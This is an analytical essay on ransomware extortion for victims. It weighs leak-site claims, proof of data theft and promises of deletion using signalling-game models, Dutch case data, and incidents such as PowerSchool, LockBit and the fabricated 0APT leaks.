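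Kjoelen, the chief information security officer of the security company Barracuda, recommends in *What a leak-site post is and what its claims are actually worth* treating a post as unconfirmed until the victim, a regulatory filing or another independent source supports it. Kjoelen also suggests treating the total number of posts as an upper bound on activity. That can't be right if activity means attacks, because victims who pay quickly often never appear on leak sites. Müller and Yannikos acknowledge that their data includes false claims and leaves out attacks that nobody posted.

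Neither they nor Sadayappan and colleagues estimate what share of posts is false, so a company named on a leak site has no reliable general rate to start from. It can look at the group's record, since a group whose earlier victims mostly confirmed its claims is more credible than a new one trying to attract partners. But a sample the company can compare with its own files is better evidence than a general rate or the group's record.

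### Why nobody can prove deletion

An extortionist needs only one copy of the data to publish it, and returning a file the victim chooses is good evidence that a copy exists. A promise of deletion covers every copy, including any on an accomplice's laptop or a rented server. The extortionist cannot prove that this promise has been kept, because no demonstration can rule out copies that the victim doesn't know about.

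Extortionists offer evidence of deletion, often a video or a log of the files being erased. But an extortionist who keeps a copy can send the same video as one who deletes them all, so the video is worthless as evidence that no copies remain.

A victim's confidence that the data was deleted should grow only slowly as time passes without a leak. If the victim thinks there is a 50% chance that the extortionist deleted everything, and that a retained copy would have a 20% chance of surfacing within a year, a year without a leak would raise the 50% to only about 56%.

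On December 28, 2024, PowerSchool received a demand for 30 bitcoin, worth about $2.85 million at the time, with a threat to leak the records of more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. It paid a ransom in January 2025, according to *School Board Update*, a summary of a Canadian regulator's findings by the law firm Hicks Morley. PowerSchool then told its customers that it had "a video confirming deletion." With help from a professional negotiator, it had also received "reasonable assurances" that no other copies existed. In March the company reported that the security firm CrowdStrike had found no sign of the data for sale or download.

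The new demands arrived in May. *PowerSchool paid a hacker’s extortion demand* (Dissent, 2025) reproduces one note, which gave the state of North Carolina 72 hours to pay 25 bitcoin. Toronto's school board also received a demand, according to The Record's *Toronto school district says data not deleted after ransom was paid*. The North Carolina note bore the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known extortion group, but Dissent could not confirm who had sent it. The schools faced the same threat whether the person PowerSchool paid had lied about deleting the data or someone else had another copy.

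Lane pleaded guilty and received a four-year prison sentence (US Department of Justice, 2025). His conviction could not establish that every copy of the data was gone. Saskatchewan's privacy commissioner wrote in a report that the data "could never be confirmed as purged" and might already have been sold (Harder, *Ransom paid to hackers over Sask. school data is ‘no guarantee’*).

Her report also shows how hard it is to confirm deletion even when the other party is a legitimate company. One Saskatchewan school division asked to cancel its PowerSchool subscriptions in January 2022. Its contract required the company to destroy the data and confirm this within five days. More than two years later, PowerSchool told the division that the server had been "decommissioned," but the data was still there for the thief to take. The division never used its contractual right to audit PowerSchool, a right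 that extortion victims don't have over the people extorting them.

LockBit provides more direct evidence because police gained access to the group's servers. The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*, published on the day it announced the takedown, reported that some of the data on LockBit's systems belonged to victims who had paid. By May 2024 the agency had concluded that LockBit "did not routinely delete stolen data once a ransom was paid." The agency openly wanted to damage the group's credibility, but that access put it in a good position to know. It did not say how many paying victims' data it found, or report that LockBit later misused the data.

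Even if LockBit had been honest, it could not have guaranteed that stolen data was deleted. It supplied its ransomware to 194 affiliates, who broke into networks and stole the data, and any of them could have kept a copy without telling the group.

The telecommunications company that Lane tried to extort in 2024 raised this problem with him. It said that someone using the same email account had told it the previous November not to pay any ransom, because several copies of the data were in circulation. Lane replied that a former member of the group had taken the data, that the group had "dealt with" him, and that "We are the only ones with a copy of this data now." Two days later he told his accomplice that he had cut the demand to $75,000. Within another week he suggested that they could sell the data if the company didn't pay.

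## The case that victims should discount the evidence

The easier it would be for an extortionist who took nothing to produce a file listing or a sample, the less a victim should trust it. Meurs and colleagues study this problem with a signalling game, a model in which the informed side chooses what to show and the other side decides how to respond. They advise victims to be cautious even when a claim seems credible.

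### How the game works

The players are an extortionist and a victim whose files are already encrypted. The game has three stages.

1. The extortionist tries to steal data and succeeds with probability α. It learns whether it succeeded. The victim knows α but not the result.
2. The extortionist demands a ransom *R* and decides whether to send evidence of theft, such as a file tree or a few files. Evidence costs *kD* to produce if the extortionist took data and *kN* if it did not. The model assumes that *kD* is smaller than *kN*, because it should be harder to invent evidence than to copy it.
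3. The victim pays or refuses. It cannot make a counteroffer.

A victim that pays loses *R* plus *L*, which covers lawyers, negotiators, sanctions checks and the distress of paying criminals. A victim that refuses loses *V*, the extra cost of recovering without the key. If the extortionist really took data, a victim that refuses also loses *T*, the additional reputational damage from publication.

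Let μ be the victim's estimate of the probability of theft after it has seen the evidence, or seen that there is none. Refusing costs *V* + μ*T* on average and paying costs *R* + *L*, so the highest ransom the victim will pay is:

*V* + μ*T* − *L*

The extortionist knows all these amounts and demands just under the limit. A victim that is sure of the theft will pay *T* more than one that is sure nothing happened, so *T* is the most that evidence of theft can add to the ransom.

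### Who sends evidence

A victim with *V* greater than *L* would pay something for the key alone. If only thieves send evidence, this victim treats evidence as proof of theft and a lack of evidence as proof that nothing was stolen. A thief can then demand *V* + *T* − *L*, and an extortionist who stole nothing can demand *V* − *L*.

This is stable only if neither type wants to switch. A thief earns an extra *T* by sending evidence, which is worthwhile if *kD* is less than *T*. An empty-handed extortionist could earn the same extra *T* with a fake, so it stays silent only if *kN* is more than *T*. If both conditions hold, there is a separating equilibrium, in which the two types behave differently and the victim can tell them apart.

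If every extortionist sends evidence, the victim's estimate stays at α, and each can demand *V* + α*T* − *L*. An extortionist that sent nothing would look empty-handed and could get only *V* − *L*. A fake adds α*T* to the ransom, so empty-handed extortionists will keep sending fakes if *kN* is less than α*T*. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which both types behave alike and the victim learns nothing new from the evidence.

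An outcome in which no thief sends evidence can also be stable. Every thief again demands *V* + α*T* − *L*. A thief that sent evidence could raise its demand by (1 − α)*T*, so thieves send none only if *kD* is more than that.

Both kinds of pooling depend on how the victim reacts to a move it did not expect. Meurs and colleagues use a standard rule called the D1 criterion, under which the victim attributes the move to the type of extortionist with the most to gain from it. The victim therefore takes unexpected silence as a sign that the extortionist stole nothing, since that type saves more by not sending evidence. It takes unexpected evidence as a sign of a real theft, because an extortionist who has the data can produce evidence more cheaply.

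If *L* is greater than *V*, the victim won't pay for the key alone, and the same reasoning gives slightly different conditions.

| Who sends evidence | Ransom | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Only thieves | *V* + *T* − *L* for thieves, *V* − *L* for others | *V* > *L* and *kD* < *T* < *kN* |
| Only thieves | *V* + *T* − *L* for thieves, nothing for others | *V* < *L* and *kD* < *V* + *T* − *L* < *kN* |
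| Everyone | *V* + α*T* − *L* | *kN* < α*T* if *V* > *L*, or *kN* < *V* + α*T* − *L* if *V* < *L* |
| Nobody | *V* + α*T* − *L* | *V* + α*T* > *L* and *kD* > (1 − α)*T* |
| Nobody | Nothing, because the victim refuses | *V* + α*T* < *L* and *kD* > *V* + *T* − *L* |

The 2023 preprint of the paper has two slips that matter to anyone checking these results. It subtracts *kN* instead of *kD* from a thief's payoff in the second row, and its summary table reverses the first inequality in the last row.

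### What happens when faking gets harder

Meurs and colleagues give an example with *T* = 6, α = 0.6, *V* = 7, *L* = 5 and *kD* = 1, in arbitrary units of money. The outcome depends on *kN*, the cost of faking evidence. The payoffs below ignore the cost of the attack and include a discount of 0.05 that makes the victim just willing to pay.

| *kN* | Who sends evidence | Ransom with evidence | Ransom without | Criminals' average payoff |
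|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Everyone | 5.6 | – | 4.35 |
| 2.5 | Everyone | 5.6 | – | 3.95 |
| 5 | All thieves and 30% of the others | 7 | 2 | 4.35 |
| 7.5 | Only thieves | 8 | 2 | 4.95 |

If *kN* is between 3.6 and 6, there is no stable outcome in which each type always does the same thing (a pure strategy). For example, when *kN* is 5 and everyone sends evidence, a fake adds only 3.6 to the ransom, so empty-handed extortionists stop sending fakes. Once they stop, evidence adds 6, so they start sending them again.

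The third row is stable because extortionists who stole nothing can fake evidence some of the time, a possibility that Meurs and colleagues leave out. When 30% of them send a fake, a victim that receives evidence is 83% sure of the theft and will pay about 7, so a fake earns exactly what it costs.

Surprisingly, the criminals' average payoff rises from 3.95 in the second row to 4.95 in the fourth, even though raising *kN* from 2.5 to 7.5 makes false claims more expensive. Meurs and colleagues explain that thieves can charge more because victims believe them, and that criminals who stole nothing no longer spend money on fakes. They warn that better monitoring and logging could make ransomware more profitable for this reason.

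But the changes in ransom cancel out. Thieves, who make up 60% of extortionists, charge 2.4 more, and the other 40% charge 3.6 less, so the average ransom is 5.6 in every row. Criminals gain overall only because that 40% no longer spend 2.5 each on fakes. Making false claims harder can therefore never help criminals by more than they currently spend on faking.

Small increases in the cost of faking also reduce the criminals' payoff. A rise from 1.5 to 2.5 cuts it by 0.4. Starting from 2.5, the cost would have to pass about 4.3 before criminals did better than at 2.5. A large enough increase does help criminals in the model, but that is a weak reason for a company to avoid keeping good logs.

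The average victim loses 10.6 in every row, because the extortionist always takes as much as the victim would lose by refusing. Making evidence harder to fake only redistributes that loss among victims. Each victim loses 10.6 when every extortionist sends evidence, but when only thieves send it, victims of theft lose 13 and the others lose 7.

This changes if the victim knows something the extortionist doesn't. Suppose everyone sends evidence, but one company has logs proving that no data left its network. It can refuse the demand of 5.6 and lose 7 instead of 10.6. In a companion model, Meurs and colleagues find that attackers earn substantially less when only the victim knows what its data is worth, and they advise victims not to reveal this while negotiating. Keeping quiet about good logs is probably wise for the same reason.

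Criminals may also be stuck sending evidence even though they would earn more if nobody did, because once victims expect evidence, a group that sends none looks as if it has nothing. If *kD* is about 2.4 and *kN* is 2.5, there is one stable outcome in which everyone sends evidence and another in which nobody does. The criminals' average payoff is 3.11 when everyone sends evidence and 5.55 when nobody has to pay for it.

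### Estimating the real values

Meurs and colleagues set α = 0.6, *T* = *L* = 10 and *V* = 20 to find out which outcome is most likely in practice. With these values, every extortionist sends evidence if *kN* is below 6, and only thieves do if *kN* is above 10 and *kD* is below 10. Meurs and colleagues think the costs *kN* and *kD* are both low in practice, which suggests pooling, with every extortionist demanding about 16. If victims could tell the two types apart, thieves would get about 20 and the others about 10.

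The numbers are partly judgment calls. Coveware had put the share of attacks involving data theft at around 80%, but Meurs and colleagues chose 60% because some stolen data is worthless. They set *V* above *L* because many victims paid before double extortion existed, which suggests that getting the files back was worth more than the other costs of paying. They kept *T* fairly low because paying does not guarantee secrecy.

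According to the paper, criminals have a reason to steal data even if bluffers can demand the same ransom, because a group benefits across many attacks from being known for theft. Some incident responders who found no trace of theft still suspected it because of the group's record. In an extension of the model where criminals can spend more to raise α, their payoff peaks at an α of around 0.9. The real figure would be lower if copying data sometimes alerts the victim before the encryption starts. Affiliates are another reason to expect a lower figure, since they can save effort by skipping the theft and still benefit from the group's name.

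The weakest part of the calibration is the claim that *kN* is low. Meurs and colleagues base it on cases in which criminals said they had taken data but most likely had not. Saying so takes no effort, but in the model a signal means sending a file tree or actual files. They also report that criminals sent a file tree in most cases where theft was likely, but not how many criminals without data did the same.

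These records fit a mixture of the two outcomes, in which nearly all extortionists claim theft but those who back up the claim are mostly the ones who stole data. A single value of *kN* can't describe both the claim and the evidence for it. A sentence in a ransom note takes no effort to fake, so the model predicts pooling and victims should ignore it. An extortionist without the data can hardly fake a file that the victim chose, which was the strongest sample in the previous section, so the model predicts separation and victims should believe it. The case for discounting is strong for bare claims, weaker for file listings and very weak for files the victim chose.

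### How well the model fits

Meurs and colleagues think the most likely outcome in their model is that every victim pays, but only 27.8% of the victims in their data did. The model is wrong here because its extortionist knows exactly how much each victim will pay, while real extortionists often can't tell whether a victim has good backups. Meurs (2025) reports in *Double-Extortion Ransomware*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, that backups were the most important factor in whether companies paid, and that companies with good backups were 27 times less inclined to pay.

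Suppose, in the same example, that half of all victims have no backups and a *V* of 7, while the other half have backups and a *V* of 3. When everyone sends evidence, the first group will pay at most 5.6 and the second at most 1.6. An extortionist that can't tell them apart earns an average of 2.8 by demanding 5.6 and 1.6 by demanding 1.6, so it should choose the higher demand, which half of its victims will refuse. The low payment rate is therefore a problem for the simple model but not for the argument that bluffers imitate thieves.

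Ransom sizes are harder to reconcile with pooling, in which victims cannot tell thieves from bluffers and should pay both about the same amount. Opening demands in the Dutch records were about six times higher where criminals had taken data, and Meurs finds that theft raised the average ransom paid 4.4 times, in an analysis that also included company revenue and insurance. This suggests that victims could often tell the difference, or at least that thieves had something more convincing to show. The evidence isn't conclusive, because capable groups may both steal more data and choose victims with more to lose.

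The ban on counteroffers may matter less than it seems. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) considers a game in which the criminal and the victim take turns making offers. If the criminal is patient enough, the ransom ends up close to the most the victim would pay, so the victim gains little by bargaining. Criminals also have many other potential victims, and a discount for one encourages the rest to hold out.

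In the Dutch cases, however, the average demand fell by 44% during negotiation. Inflated opening demands may explain some of that drop, but victims who bargain probably keep some of the money that the model assigns to the extortionist, so better evidence would have some value to them. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, 2025) models the bargaining directly. In its model, the number of rounds depends on the limits each side has set for itself, and the attacker's threat can gain or lose credibility.

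The model also assumes that paying reduces the damage from publication. *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* (Li and Liao, 2021) examines an attacker that has no reputation to protect and meets the victim only once. Once paid, the attacker gains nothing by returning the files and sells the data whenever the price exceeds the cost of selling. A victim that expects this should not pay, even with perfect proof that the attacker has the data.

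Most large groups have a reputation to protect, so this is an extreme case. But a victim that only half believes the promise of secrecy should count only half of the publication damage, which reduces *T* in the example from 6 to 3. With *kN* at 2.5, the share of empty-handed extortionists who send a fake then falls from 100% to 30%. Evidence of theft therefore becomes more reliable when victims stop trusting promises to delete the data, because faking it earns less.

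### What AI does to the cost of faking

Generative AI could lower *kN*, since a language model can quickly invent a plausible folder tree or set of contracts. In the example, if *kN* fell from 7.5 to 2.5, empty-handed extortionists would start to send fakes and could demand 5.6 instead of 2. Thieves' demand would drop from 8 to 5.6, because victims could no longer tell real evidence from fake. Capable groups therefore have a reason to offer evidence that AI can't imitate, such as returning files the victim picks.

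AI also helps real thieves present what they took. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes FulcrumSec, a group that began operating around September 2025. In June 2026 it claimed to have taken 700,717 files from the drug company Novo Nordisk, said that a team of AI agents had analysed private AI models found among the files, and demanded $25 million. After an earlier attack on the technology company Avnet, it gave researchers a finished report with a complete file listing and a description and images of the files. FulcrumSec claimed to have paid for the AI summary with an OpenAI access key stolen from the victim.

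GuidePoint Security's *Ransomware Insights from Q2 2026* (2026) likewise finds that criminals use AI to analyse stolen data and strengthen their negotiating position rather than to create new attack methods. In the model, this use of AI lowers *kD* and makes theft more profitable.

A written analysis of the stolen data may take less time and money to fake than to produce from the files. In Insurance Business' *Ransomware gangs are using AI to fake your clients' legal exposure*, two lawyers at the firm Kennedys said that some groups now send victims AI-written reports on what they took and which regulators will get involved. Alexandra O'Hare said that running stolen data through an AI model at scale still takes more time and money than most smaller attackers can spare. Her colleague Arran Roberts said that outsiders can't tell whether a report comes from the actual files or from a generic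 template.

Filling in a template takes less work than analyzing a terabyte of documents, so faking such a report (*kN*) probably takes less effort than producing a real one (*kD*). If so, the report can't separate thieves from bluffers, because any report worth a thief's effort is also worth faking. A victim should judge such a report only by any confidential details it contains.

### Fabricated and recycled leaks

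The best-documented fabrication of 2026 came from 0APT, a supposed ransomware group that appeared on January 28. GuidePoint Security's *GRITREP* (2026) reports that the group named more than 200 victims in about a week, a mix of generic names and real companies. At least two of the real companies investigated in depth and found no intrusion.

The files on 0APT's site were large but had no meaningful content. GuidePoint Security noticed "file trees" of more than 20 GB, though a text list of files should be under 10 MB. DataBreach.com's *How 0apt is Using Random Noise to Fake a Ransomware Empire* (2026) argues that the group used random noise to imitate stolen data. Halcyon (2026), an anti-ransomware company, found that downloads were either endless random data or empty. Downloads were also so slow that ZeroFox's *0APT Syndicate Lacking Credibility* (2026) estimated one sample would take 7,000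 days to download.

In April a rival group, KryBit, broke into 0APT's servers and published its logs. Halcyon's *0APT vs KryBit* (2026) concludes from the logs that 0APT invented all 190-plus of its original victims and took no data from any of them. KryBit wanted to embarrass 0APT, which had just leaked KryBit's data, but the logs match what investigators had found months earlier.

Recorded Future's *Dealing with AI-Generated Extortion* presents 0APT as a case of AI-generated extortion and says that data from a second group, ALP-001, may also have been AI-generated, but it gives no forensic evidence for either. ZeroFox more cautiously gives a "roughly even chance" that 0APT compiled its samples with simple AI tools. Generating random noise does not require AI, although a language model might have invented the company names. ITPro's *Nearly 50 million Europcar customer records put up for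 sale* describes a similar dispute over an earlier dataset, which one expert thought criminals had made with generative AI. None of these accounts shows that AI produced a fake sample.

0APT probably wanted to fool other criminals more than the companies it named. It asked would-be affiliates for one bitcoin, then about $67,000, to join its programme. A group called Mogilevich ran the same kind of fraud in 2024 and claimed to have made $85,000 from it. GuidePoint Security cites a clearer case of deceiving a victim, in which the person behind RansomedVC admitted to inventing data for that purpose in September 2023. That was before the current AI tools, so at least one extortionist evidently found it worthwhile to fake a sample without them.

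Reusing old leaked data is an even easier way to fake a breach. Daily Security Review's *Group-IB Exposes Five Brokers Fabricating Breach Alerts From Old Leaks* (2026) summarises research on five sellers who together post 500 to 1,000 false advertisements for company data each month. Their data comes from old leaks, including a 2021 leak of Facebook data. Because the records are real, they can pass a superficial check that random noise would fail. Banks in the Gulf region have launched full investigations because of these posts.

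For a public listing, *kN* was therefore close to zero even without AI. Better forgery matters more for samples that someone will read but can't compare with an original. A company can check a supposed payroll file against its own payroll, but it has much more trouble checking files that supposedly came from a supplier. Customers and journalists usually have nothing to compare a sample with.

### How far to discount

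A victim can give an extortionist's claim no weight without ruling out theft. In the pooling outcome, the claim leaves the probability of theft at α, so a company that finds its servers encrypted and receives a boilerplate claim of theft should start from something like the 77% in Mandiant's 2025 cases.

A leak-site post is much less likely to be true if the company it names has no other sign of an attack. GuidePoint Security advises companies named by 0APT that the post is almost certainly invented if they have found no ransom note or encrypted files and have not heard from the group. 0APT's false listings reportedly still led some real companies to start incident response (Intel 471, 2026). That may have been reasonable for a company that could check its logs in a few hours, since missing a theft can be expensive even when one is unlikely.

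Too much scepticism also causes problems. UK data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a notifiable breach after becoming aware of it. Insurance Business warns that a company may report too early because of an exaggerated claim, or miss the deadline because it dismissed a true one. It advises companies not to notify anyone until their own investigation has caught up, but notes that the deadline can arrive long before an investigation ends. O'Hare suggests using the criminals' report to decide which files the forensic team should check first, which is useful even if most of the report is false.

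## Whether giving proof helps the extortionist or the victim

A list of stolen files makes a threat to publish more believable, but it also lets the victim see what the extortionists would publish. A company that finds its customer records on the list may decide to pay, while one that finds only old brochures may stop worrying. Extortionists usually can't tell which kind of company they are dealing with, so sending the list is a risk.

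### Six Dutch cases

For their 2023 study, Meurs and colleagues collected 525 attacks reported to the Dutch police and 117 handled by an incident response firm, which helps victims investigate and recover. They excluded failed attempts, attacks without encryption and attacks on individuals, leaving 354 police cases and 98 from the firm, or 452 in total. They describe six of these cases in detail, and in all six the criminals claimed to have stolen data.

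| Evidence besides the claim | What the victim thought | Backups | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Did not believe the claim | Inadequate | Paid for decryption |
| None | Was not confident of theft | Not described | Refused |
| None | Was not confident of theft | Inadequate | Paid for decryption |
| None | Was not confident of theft | Not described | Refused |
| List of archive files | Criminals had customer data | Working | Paid to prevent publication |
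| List of files | Data was unimportant | Working | Refused, and the criminals published the data |

The four organisations that saw no evidence all doubted the claim, including the one with the five-day deadline. Two of them paid anyway because they couldn't restore their files. In a note to one of those two, the criminal had threatened to sell its data, alert regulators and make offers to its competitors, but never mentioned the data again during the negotiation. Nothing from any of the four appeared on a leak site. The absence of leaks supports the doubts of the two that refused to pay, but it is weak evidence for the two that paid, since a criminal who had stolen their data might not publish it after payment.

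The two organisations that received lists could both recover from backups, so they had little need for a key. One paid only to keep its customers' data private, while the other decided that publication would cost it less than the ransom. Meurs and colleagues conclude that the list helped the criminals in the first case and backfired in the second. Both organisations believed the data was theirs, so the difference seems to have come from what the lists contained.

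The six cases are illustrations, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs. Meurs and colleagues report that in the full records some thieves showed evidence and some didn't, and the same was true of apparent bluffers. But their payment statistics compare attacks with and without theft, and don't separate victims by whether they saw evidence.

### Theft and the size of the ransom

Victims paid in 37.5% of the cases where Meurs and colleagues believed criminals had taken data, and in 28.9% of those where they believed none had been taken. First demands averaged €2.96 million in the first group and €0.47 million in the second, a ratio of about six. During bargaining, criminals cut the average demand by 40% in the first group, to €1.77 million, and by about 70% in the second, to €0.14 million, which raised the ratio to about 13.

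The difference in payment rates is less certain than the reported p-value suggests. Meurs and colleagues give a p-value of 0.02, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance only 2% of the time if theft made no difference. But a standard chi-squared test on those two rates can't produce that result from 452 attacks, since even an even split between the groups would give a p-value of about 0.05. The comparison probably used fewer attacks, because the theft rates for the two sources rest on only 232. With that number, the p-value would be about 0.16. It is also unclear which attacks make up the 28.9% group, because the paper's overall count puts 49.6% of attacks under theft and the other 50.4% under "unknown".

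Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, analysed an overlapping set of records in two steps. Most victims pay nothing, so the average ransom depends both on how many victims pay and on how much the payers hand over:

expected ransom = probability of paying × average ransom among those who pay

The study uses a hurdle model, which estimates the two parts separately. Each estimate accounts for the year, the victim's revenue, insurance and backups, and whether the case came from the police, the response firm or both. The descriptive figures cover 430 attacks, and the regression covers the 382 with complete information.

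| | Confirmed theft | No confirmed theft | Effect of theft after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims who paid | 40% (35 of 88) | 25% (82 of 332) | Odds 1.3 times higher, not significant (p = 0.54) |
| Average ransom among payers | €1.23 million | €89,000 | 4.4 times larger (p < 0.001) |

The abstract gives 5.5 times instead of 4.4, but the regression table supports 4.4, since its coefficient is 1.49 and *e*^1.49 is about 4.4. A later paper by Meurs and colleagues repeats 5.5 and puts the number of attacks at 429.

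Even the lower figure is a large effect. The 35 payers with confirmed theft paid about €43 million, or 85% of the ransom money in the records. The raw gap in average ransoms is almost 14 to 1, but much of it disappears in the adjusted estimate, probably because thieves tended to hit richer and better-insured companies.

### Why overlapping records gave different answers

The difference in payment rates between victims with and without data theft shrinks after adjustment, and the response firm's clients are a likely reason. About 52% of them paid, against 21% of the victims known only to the police. In the 2023 study, theft was also more common in the firm's cases, at 53% against 43%. Without adjustment, some of the difference between the firm's clients and other victims therefore looks like an effect of theft. Those clients may have been in more serious trouble to begin with, and the firm's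 investigators may have been better at finding signs of theft.

The adjusted result leaves open the possibility that theft affects whether victims pay. Its 95% confidence interval runs from odds about 0.6 times as high to about 3 times as high. The unadjusted rates of 40% and 25% correspond to odds twice as high, which is well inside that range. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither can rule out a fairly large effect.

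The two studies also classified theft differently. Both relied mainly on logs and leak sites, but the 2023 study had an "unknown" category and classified about half of its attacks as theft. *Ransomware Economics* recorded theft only as yes or no, and counted 88 thefts in 420 attacks, or 21%. Its "no" group probably includes many thefts that nobody could confirm, which would make attacks with and without theft look more alike than they are.

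Using leak sites to confirm theft creates another bias. Criminals mostly publish the data of victims who refuse to pay, so thefts from victims who paid are harder to confirm. This makes payment after theft look less common than it is. Better detection among the firm's clients, who often pay, has the opposite effect, and the records don't show which effect is larger.

Another study by Meurs and colleagues, which divides negotiations into six stages, used 481 incidents from the same sources. It again found no significant link between data theft and the victim's willingness to negotiate or decision to pay. But criminals who had taken data were more willing to negotiate and gave smaller discounts. Across the studies, theft is associated with larger ransoms, but the evidence that it persuades more victims to pay is weak.

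That makes sense if most victims pay because they can't restore their files. Stolen data then gives the extortionist a reason to demand more from a victim who would probably have paid anyway. The organisation that paid to protect its customers' data is an exception, but it may not be a rare one. In *Ransomware Economics*, 13 victims with fully recoverable backups still paid, and their average ransom was about €1.5 million, 30 times the average for victims with no backups. Some of them presumably paid to keep their data secret, but companies with good backups may also hold more valuable data. After adjustment, backups had no significant effect on the amount paid.

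### When only the victim knows what the data is worth

In the one-sided signalling game, the extortionist knows whether it stole data and how much publication would hurt the victim. In practice, the extortionist often doesn't know how much it would hurt, because there may be millions of files, many in a language it can't read, and judging which ones are sensitive can take inside knowledge. Meurs and colleagues therefore built a two-sided model in which the extortionist knows whether it took data but only the victim knows what the data is worth.

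As before, *V* is the extra cost of recovering without the key, *L* is the cost of paying apart from the ransom, and *T* is the damage from publication. *T* now has a high value *T*₁ with probability β and a low value *T*₀ otherwise. A victim that is sure of the theft will pay up to *T* + *V* − *L*. The extortionist has to choose one demand without knowing which kind of victim it faces. It should choose the higher demand, which only victims with valuable data will pay, if:

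β(*T*₁ + *V* − *L*) > *T*₀ + *V* − *L*

If *V* = 7, *L* = 5 and *T* is equally likely to be 10 or 2, a victim with valuable data will pay up to 12 and one with unimportant data up to 4. An extortionist that could tell them apart would charge each victim its limit and earn 8 on average. One that couldn't would earn an average of 6 by demanding 12, since only half the victims would pay, or 4 by demanding 4, which all of them would pay. Its best single demand is therefore 12, and its average income is 2, or a quarter, lower than if it could tell the victims apart. This calculation leaves out the cost of producing evidence and assumes that the victim believes the data was stolen.

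In Meurs and colleagues' examples, the extortionist earns 18% to 23% less when the high and low demands are equally profitable. The loss is smaller otherwise and disappears if all victims are alike.

Victims don't necessarily gain what the extortionist loses. In the worked example, a victim with valuable data still pays its full 12. A victim with unimportant data refuses and loses 9, the same as if it had paid 4 and borne the other costs of 5. The extortionist earns less only because victims with unimportant data refuse to pay. Secrecy saves victims money only when valuable data is rare enough for the extortionist to choose the low demand.

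| Victims with valuable data | Best single demand | Extortionist's average income | Income with full knowledge | Average saving per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

The table also shows how one company's precautions can help another. If enough companies remove or protect their sensitive files to bring the share down from 50% to 25%, the extortionist's best demand falls from 12 to 4. A company that did nothing and still has valuable data then saves 8. Meurs and colleagues argue that companies will invest too little in protecting data because this benefit goes to others, and that this could justify government support.

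The advice to keep the value of the data private also applies to the proof step. A company that asks to see its payroll database tells the extortionist what it is worried about, which it can avoid by picking files at random. Criminals can also try to work out the data's value themselves. In the GTG-2002 case, the criminal had an AI system analyse the stolen financial records before setting each ransom. In the example, working out the value perfectly would be worth up to 2 per victim to the criminal.

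### When the list tells the victim what was taken

The two-sided model assumes the victim knows from the start what its data is worth. Meurs and colleagues acknowledge that a victim may struggle to value stolen data when it doesn't know which files are gone. The Dutch organisation that refused to pay was in this position until it read the criminals' list of stolen files.

The example changes a good deal if neither side knows the value at first. A victim that is sure of the theft but doesn't know what was taken expects damage of 6, the average of 10 and 2. It will pay up to 6 + 7 − 5 = 8, so an extortionist that keeps the list to itself can charge every victim 8. Once the extortionist sends the list, each victim knows whether its limit is 12 or 4. The extortionist still doesn't know, so the most it can earn is an average of 6 per victim, 2 less than if it had kept the list to itself.

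A victim that doubts the theft will pay less without the list, so the extortionist has more to gain by sending it. If the victim thinks theft has probability μ, it will pay up to 2 + 6μ without the list. Assuming the list removes all doubt, sending it is profitable only if μ is below two thirds. The table shows the extortionist's average income from this victim and from one with backups, whose *V* is 3 instead of 7. It uses theft rates of 60%, from the calibration by Meurs and colleagues, and 77%, from Mandiant's 2025 cases.

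| How sure the victim is of theft | No backups, list withheld | No backups, list sent | Backups, list withheld | Backups, list sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.6 | 6 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 77% | 6.6 | 6 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 100% | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

When a victim has backups, the extortionist benefits from sending the list whenever there is any doubt about the theft. The extortionist can charge 8 if the data turns out to be valuable and gets nothing if it doesn't. The two Dutch organisations that received lists fit this pattern. Sending lists could therefore be a good policy for extortionists, even though it failed against one of these organisations.

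The calculation assumes that a victim doesn't become suspicious when no list arrives. In the signalling game, victims learn to treat silence as a sign of a bluff, so an extortionist may have to send a list it would rather withhold. The extortionist could also send a few alarming documents, which would prove the theft without revealing that the rest were harmless.

A full list of the stolen files is therefore often more useful to the victim than a few samples, because the list helps it estimate the damage and decide whom to warn. A returned file is still better proof of theft. In the example, a victim that is sure of the theft and has no backups loses 13 on average whether or not it sees the list. With the list, victims with unimportant data lose 9 and those with valuable data lose 17. A company that suspects its stolen files are unimportant has the most to gain from asking for the list.

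Asking for proof also takes time. In Zhang's bargaining model, the encrypted data becomes less valuable to the victim with each round, because paying can't recover losses that have already happened. Suppose an outage would cost a company €3 million, spread evenly over 30 days. After three days of exchanging lists and test files, it has lost €300,000, and the key can save it at most €2.7 million. The delay therefore also lowers the most that the extortionist can charge for the key. A company with working backups can recover while it waits for the list, so the delay costs it much less.

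### Measuring the effect of proof

The Dutch payment figures don't distinguish thieves who sent a complete list of the stolen data from those who sent nothing. The larger ransoms could therefore reflect convincing evidence, victims with more to lose, or a group's reputation for stealing data.

Negotiation transcripts are better evidence because they record what the extortionist showed and when. Meurs and colleagues collected 237 transcripts from 23 groups for their six-stage study. None of the 43 chats with ten messages or fewer ended in payment, compared with 44% of those with 51 to 100 messages and 45% of those with more than 100. Proof could be part of the reason, since choosing and returning test files takes several messages. But victims seriously considering payment probably also write more and ask for more proof. The researchers recorded message counts, prices and outcomes but didn't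 analyse what the two sides wrote, so they can't separate these explanations.

Cerutti, Giacomin and colleagues analysed the wording of ransomware negotiations in *Preliminary Insights in the Language of Extortion in Ransomware Dialogues* (2026). They used the language model GPT-4o to label each message in a public collection of transcripts, and people then checked the labels. One label gives the type of statement, such as an instruction or a promise, and another gives its role in the argument, such as applying pressure, appealing to fairness or stating facts. The opening messages are mainly instructions and basic information. Bargaining is most common in the middle, and factual statements are most common in roughly the last third.

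These labels are too broad to separate proof from other messages. An offer to decrypt sample files counts as an instruction because it asks the victim to send something, but a request to confirm payment within 24 hours also counts as one. The label for facts includes both a screenshot of encrypted folders and technical updates near the end of a deal. Cerutti and colleagues also don't connect the labels to whether the victim paid. They suggest a follow-up on chats with explicit bargaining to find out which arguments lower the ransom.

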